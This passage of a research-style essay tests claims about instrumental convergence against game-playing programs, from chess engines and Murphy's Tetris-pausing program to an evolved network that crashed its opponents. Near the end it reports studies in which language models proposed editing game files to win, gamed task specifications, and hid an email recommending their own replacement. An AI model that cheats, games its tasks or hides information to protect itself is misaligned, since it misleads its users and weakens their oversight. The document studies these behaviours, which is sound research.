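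In the first variant, players may capture their own pieces. AlphaZero did this in 52.5% of games, and about 1% of these captures removed its own queen. The researchers considered most of the queen captures unnecessary, since AlphaZero was already winning and had no incentive to win quickly. In the second variant, stalemating the opponent counts as a win. Stalemate decided 37.2% of the games that had a winner, partly because AlphaZero often chose stalemate when it could also have given checkmate. Under that rule, all six final positions in the example would be wins for White, and without discounting, all three of White's first moves would be equally good.

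This behaviour may not require a neural network. *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?* mentions a version of another engine, Komodo, that also dragged out endgames. Like Leela, it used Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates on promising lines instead of examining every move to the same depth. According to one contributor, Komodo's developers blamed the combination of this search with endgame tablebases, which are databases of solved positions with few pieces. This account is second-hand, but it fits the explanation, since a tablebase that reports only whether a position is won, drawn or lost gives every winning move the same score.

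### What Leela's developers changed

The moves-left head gave Leela's developers a way to break the tie. *Road to Perfection* (Haque, 2021) lists it among the features that Leela has and the original AlphaZero lacked. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters*, the search can use it to add a bonus to moves that shorten a win, by default at most 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. The bonus applies only when the score is above 0.80 or below −0.80, which means that one side is close to winning. A bonus of that size can decide between winning moves that score 0.97 and 0.96, but it can't make Leela give up a win for a draw, which scores 0.

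The same setting rewards longer losses. Leela puts off an inevitable checkmate because its programmers wrote a rule that favours delay, so the behaviour isn't evidence of an urge to survive. Without the rule, every loss would score −1, and Leela would have no reason to delay checkmate or hurry towards it.

The engine also has an optional rule for endgames in the tablebases, which allows only the winning moves that lead soonest to a capture or pawn move. This speeds up the win but doesn't guarantee the fastest one. Developers wouldn't need such rules if the goal of winning already favoured short games.

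### What pieces are worth to a program that plays to win

An agent that plays to win benefits from pieces and freedom of movement, at least while the result is in doubt. Beginners learn that a knight or bishop is worth about three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. *Inferring Piece Value in Chess and Chess Variants* (Pav, 2025) also describes a nineteenth-century method that counts how many squares each piece can reach on an empty board, averaged over all the squares where it could stand. Because this method counts only options, it roughly estimates what the pieces would be worth if nothing else mattered.

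*Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* derives piece values from game results instead. The researchers fitted a formula that predicts who wins from the difference in the number of each kind of piece, then expressed each piece's weight in pawns. In the Torpedo variant, pawns can advance two squares from anywhere on the board. In Pawn-sideways, they can step sideways in addition to their usual moves.

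| Piece | Squares it can reach | The same count in pawns | AlphaZero, classical chess | AlphaZero, Torpedo | AlphaZero, Pawn-sideways |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 5.25 | 3 | 3.05 | 2.25 | 1.80 |
| Bishop | 8.75 | 5 | 3.33 | 2.46 | 1.98 |
| Rook | 14 | 8 | 5.63 | 3.58 | 2.99 |
| Queen | 22.75 | 13 | 9.50 | 7.12 | 5.92 |

Counting squares ranks the pieces in the right order but overrates the bishop, rook and queen, presumably because other pieces block them on a real board. The variants provide a cleaner comparison. Giving pawns more moves raises their value relative to every other piece, until a knight is worth less than two pawns. Much of a piece's usefulness therefore seems to come from its mobility. But the pawn always counts as 1, so the figures can't show whether material as a whole matters more in one variant than in another.

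AlphaZero started with no piece values because it learned only from games against itself. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) examined when human chess concepts appeared during a million steps of training, by trying to predict the network's evaluation of a position from them. Material became a useful predictor after about 16,000 steps, and mobility, threats and king safety after about 32,000. The weights of the individual pieces settled near the conventional values after 128,000 steps.

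McGrath and colleagues also trained simple formulas, called probes, to read concepts from the network's internal activity. A probe could tell whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, more accurately in the later layers. The network therefore seems to compute a danger on the board that any player who wants to win has to avoid, but it receives no information about the machine it runs on.

The researchers warn that these methods reveal correlations and can't establish what causes the network's evaluations. The cause might be something that usually accompanies extra material. Even so, together with the piece values, the results are good evidence that material and mobility help a player win.

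The piece values are much weaker evidence of convergence, which requires usefulness across many goals. The variants change how the pieces move, but in all but one the goal is still to checkmate the opponent. In that one, stalemate counts as a win, and the values hardly change, with a knight worth 2.95 pawns and a queen 8.96.

AlphaZero wastes queens in won positions, which also shows that material matters in these programs only as a means. The search chooses moves by their expected result, and a queen improves the expected result only while the game is still in doubt. A program that also gave weight to material for its own sake would keep the queen in a won position. Bostrom's account of instrumental value predicts the observed behaviour, since a means loses its value once the end no longer depends on it.

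### When the aim is to lose

Reversing the goal is a better test. In antichess, or losing chess, a player wins by having no legal move left, usually because they have lost all their pieces. Pav lists two other rule changes: a player who can capture must do so, and the king is an ordinary piece that can be captured.

Pav estimated piece values from games between people on the chess site Lichess, using the players' ratings to correct for differences in skill. In antichess, the pieces have negative values that are smaller in absolute size than those in standard chess, and Pav believes that position matters far more than material. For example, Watkins announced in *Losing Chess* a computer proof that White wins by first moving the king's pawn one square, whatever Black does. Pav says that Black wins easily if White moves the queen's pawn one square instead, even though both moves leave every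 piece on the board.

The minus signs may not mean that losing a piece helps a player win. A player about to win at antichess has almost no pieces left, so having fewer pieces would be correlated with winning even if losing one early did not help. Pav acknowledges that analyzing existing games may not reveal causes. Experiments in which programs learn by playing themselves avoid the differences in human skill, but not this problem. Droste and Fürnkranz ran such experiments for suicide chess (a close relative of antichess) and two other variants, and the learned values were quite different from those of standard chess.

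Players' advice suggests that pieces remain useful for a while even when the aim is to lose them. According to Lichess' *Blind mode tutorial*, losing the queen in the opening is wasteful, but keeping it too long is dangerous. A lone knight is terrible in the endgame, while two knights can be okay. The tutorial describes a piece's mobility as both its greatest asset and its greatest liability. Rooks and bishops control a lot of space, but an opponent can force one of them to capture piece after piece until its owner has lost.

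The liability arises because captures are compulsory in antichess. A new capture there rules out every move that isn't a capture, whereas in ordinary chess it adds one more move to choose from. An extra option can therefore hurt a player, as the extra pawn did in the endgame against two knights.

Antichess is a clear case where keeping material stops being a good subgoal when the goal changes, but it isn't quite the comparison that the power-seeking theorems make, because antichess changes the rules too. Under the ordinary rules, the effect of reversing the goal depends on the opponent. A player who wants to be checkmated by someone trying to win can give pieces away. If the opponent refuses to give checkmate, the player has to force it, which composers of chess problems call a selfmate, and extra pieces help by taking away the opponent's other moves.

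### The program that paused Tetris

*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes the best-known case of a program keeping a game from ending. The paper was published at a humorous conference, but the program is real. It plays games for the Nintendo Entertainment System, a console with 2,048 bytes of general memory, and needs no description of the rules.

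The program analyzes a short recording of a person playing. It looks for memory locations whose values tend to rise, such as those that hold the score or the level number, and combines them into a measure of progress. It then plays inside an emulator, which is software that imitates the console. It chooses each sequence of button presses by trying out many possible continuations and picking the sequence that does best by its measure.

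This worked well for Super Mario Bros. and very badly for Tetris, in which the player has to pack falling blocks into complete rows. Placing a block earns a few points, so the program piled blocks up as fast as it could and never completed a row. Just before the next block would have ended the game, it paused the game and left it paused.

The program paused because it had an incentive to do so, since its measure rated pausing above losing. Murphy's explanation of a similar case in Bubble Bobble suggests why. There, the program also paused when things looked bad, once for about a thousand frames, until it found a promising continuation. Murphy thinks the paused game counted as modest progress because some memory values, such as the position in the music, were still advancing.

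This was possible because the emulator showed the program what would follow each button press, including the end of the game, and the pause button let the program stop the game before that end. In decision-process terms, the paused game is a state where the agent can stay indefinitely without losing any of the continuations it had before. A chess program has no such state because its outputs are legal moves, and each one advances the game.

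Murphy's program didn't always avoid "death". In Bubble Bobble it wasted its first few lives, apparently because losing a life quickly moved the character to a corner of the screen, and it became careful only on its last life. Losing at Tetris wouldn't have switched off the console or the program, so by pausing, the program avoided a final position within the game, much as a chess player avoids checkmate.

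The case agrees with the prediction that most reward functions favour staying out of a "game over" state, but gives it little support. Murphy's measure consists entirely of numbers that go up, so it can't represent a goal such as reducing an opponent's health. Murphy gives this limitation as a reason for the program's poor results in a karate game. Such a measure tends to favour any state in which some counter keeps running, so it is far from a randomly chosen goal.

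### Moves that crashed the opponent

Another program affected something outside its game using only moves within the game. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, describes a 1997 tournament in a graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin. The students' programs played a version of tic-tac-toe on an infinite board, where five in a row wins. One student used simulated evolution, repeatedly keeping and varying the networks that won most often.

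The network received the board as input and gave a square as output, and its encoding allowed squares enormously far away. The evolved network won many games by choosing one of these squares at the start. The other programs enlarged their representation of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, and so forfeited.

This network's inputs and outputs were almost as confined as a chess program's. It received only the board position and could only choose squares, so it could not have represented its opponents' memory or planned to exhaust it. The incentive came from the selection process, which favoured whatever won, and in the actual tournament an opponent's crash counted as a win. The environment in which the networks evolved therefore included a state in which the opponent had crashed, which a decision process written from the rules of tic-tac-toe would omit.

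This is a real example of the possibility that the causal diagrams raised with the owner impressed by a brilliant game. The network's moves affected its score through another program's memory, and evolution selected for this effect without any understanding of it. Chess programs have less opportunity to do this because their moves can only refer to the 64 squares of the board. But if developers selected chess programs by their results against one badly written opponent, they could end up with one that steers towards positions that make the opponent crash.

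Nothing in the tournament rewarded staying switched on or acquiring computers, and evolution produced neither behaviour.

### Language models facing a lost game

Language models can represent both a game and the computer that runs it. *Winning at All Cost* (Malmqvist, 2025) tested what three of them, OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and DeepSeek's r1, would do in a tic-tac-toe game they were bound to lose. The opponent already had two ways to complete a line, and the model could block only one.

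Malmqvist gave each model a written description of the game and of a fictional computer whose files stored the position and ran the program. The description listed commands for changing the files, making a legal move, or leaving the session. Each model answered once with the action it would take, and Malmqvist compared the answers under six system prompts, the instructions a model receives before the task.

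| System prompt | Answers that would change the files | Answers that would leave |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Aim to win | 0–6% | 0% |
| Do anything to win | 28–62% | 0% |
| Play as an "evil" agent whose aim is to win | 11–75% | 0% |
| Always find a creative way to win | 63–81% | 0% |
| Never consider a move that would lead to losing | 0–3% | 51–66% |

The ranges cover the three models. On average across all six prompts, o3-mini proposed changing the files in 37.1% of its answers, r1 in 27.5% and o1 in 17.5%.

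The chess robot argument assumes an agent with a model of the world beyond the board and an action that affects that world. An ordinary chess program has neither, but the description supplied both. An agent that only maximized its chance of winning would have changed the files whenever its goal was to win. But when simply told to win, o1 and r1 always chose a legal move, even though it led to defeat. The models' behaviour depended heavily on how the prompt described the goal, and they seem to have treated playing by the rules as part of the task unless something suggested otherwise. Asking for a "creative" way to win, even when the game looks hopeless, arguably invites them to break the rules, so the high rates under that prompt are poor evidence of what models do uninvited.

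The last prompt, which told models never to consider a losing move, produced the opposite of self-preservation. The models ended the session in more than half of their answers, because a player who leaves doesn't lose on the board. Murphy's program also avoided defeat, but by pausing the game rather than leaving it. Omohundro set aside goals that favour turning oneself off because he considered them perverse, but a fairly ordinary instruction not to lose had a similar effect here.

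Malmqvist points out that models might act differently on a real computer, and that describing the files so explicitly may have prompted the behavior. The study also didn't compare the models with people. The three models date from late 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages don't show how current systems behave.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes such earlier board-game tests as toy settings and uses a wider range of tasks. Specification gaming means scoring well on a task in a way its designers or users didn't intend. The paper's eight settings include data entry, sales, customer service and programming, but no board games. All the leading models in the study gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the settings.

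They also compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had further trained the first model to make the second, mainly with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The second model gamed its tasks more often in every pair, a relative increase of 32% to 170%. Part of the increase may reflect ability, since some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to find the loophole. This is roughly what one would expect from Turner and Tadepalli's account of Montezuma's Revenge, in which a better algorithm finds outcomes that a weaker one never reaches. Forbidding an exploit, or letting the model give up, made gaming much less common but did not eliminate it.

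One setting comes close to the question of shutdown. The model sorts a user's emails, and one recommends replacing the user's email assistant, which is the model itself. In a control version, the email recommends replacing a different assistant. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues measure how much more often the model hides the first email than the second. They interpret a difference as a sign that the model cares about its rating, so self-protection would be a means to a good score. The model can protect itself this way only because it reads messages about its replacement and decides whether the user sees them.

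### The cases side by side

Nobody chose these cases to test the theorems. People passed on the stories about Tetris and tic-tac-toe because they were surprising, and nobody counted the programs that lost without doing anything unusual. The two studies of language models deliberately created situations in which breaking the rules would be advantageous. These cases therefore don't show how often game programs in general prolong games or act outside them.

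To properly test a claim about "most" reward functions, researchers would keep the game and the training method fixed, permute the rewards among the final positions, and train a program for each permutation. They could then count how many programs continued when they could have ended the game. A single program with a single goal can't confirm or refute a claim about proportions, so the paused game of Tetris doesn't confirm it, and Leela wouldn't refute it even if it now finishes its games promptly.

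Chess engines have no means of resisting being switched off, so the fact that none resists is also no evidence about systems with wider access.

| System | What it could observe and affect | Prediction for its goal | Observation | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela, before the moves-left bonus | Chess positions; legal moves | Without discounting, all certain wins are equally good | A user reported shuffling and needless sacrifices in won games | Tie |
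| Leela, with the bonus | The same, plus an estimate of the game's length | Shorter wins and longer losses | The developers hoped for less shuffling | Designer's rule |
| AlphaZero in chess variants | Positions; legal moves | Material matters only while it affects the result | Extra pieces went with winning, but it sometimes captured its own queen when already ahead | Incentive while the result was open, then a tie |
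| Antichess players | Positions; legal moves, with captures compulsory | Reversing the goal can reverse the value of pieces | Pieces had negative value, though mobility was still useful at times | Incentive |
| Murphy's program | The console's memory; all its buttons, including pause | It avoids "game over" if that state looks worse than waiting | It paused Tetris just before losing | Incentive |
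| Evolved tic-tac-toe network | The board; squares at almost any distance | Selection favours any move that leads to more wins | Its distant moves crashed opponents | Incentive from the selection process |
| Malmqvist's language models | A description of a game, its files and its opponent; proposals only | A pure maximizer of wins would always change the files | 0–6% did so when told to win, and 63–81% when told to be creative | Incentive that depended on the instructions |
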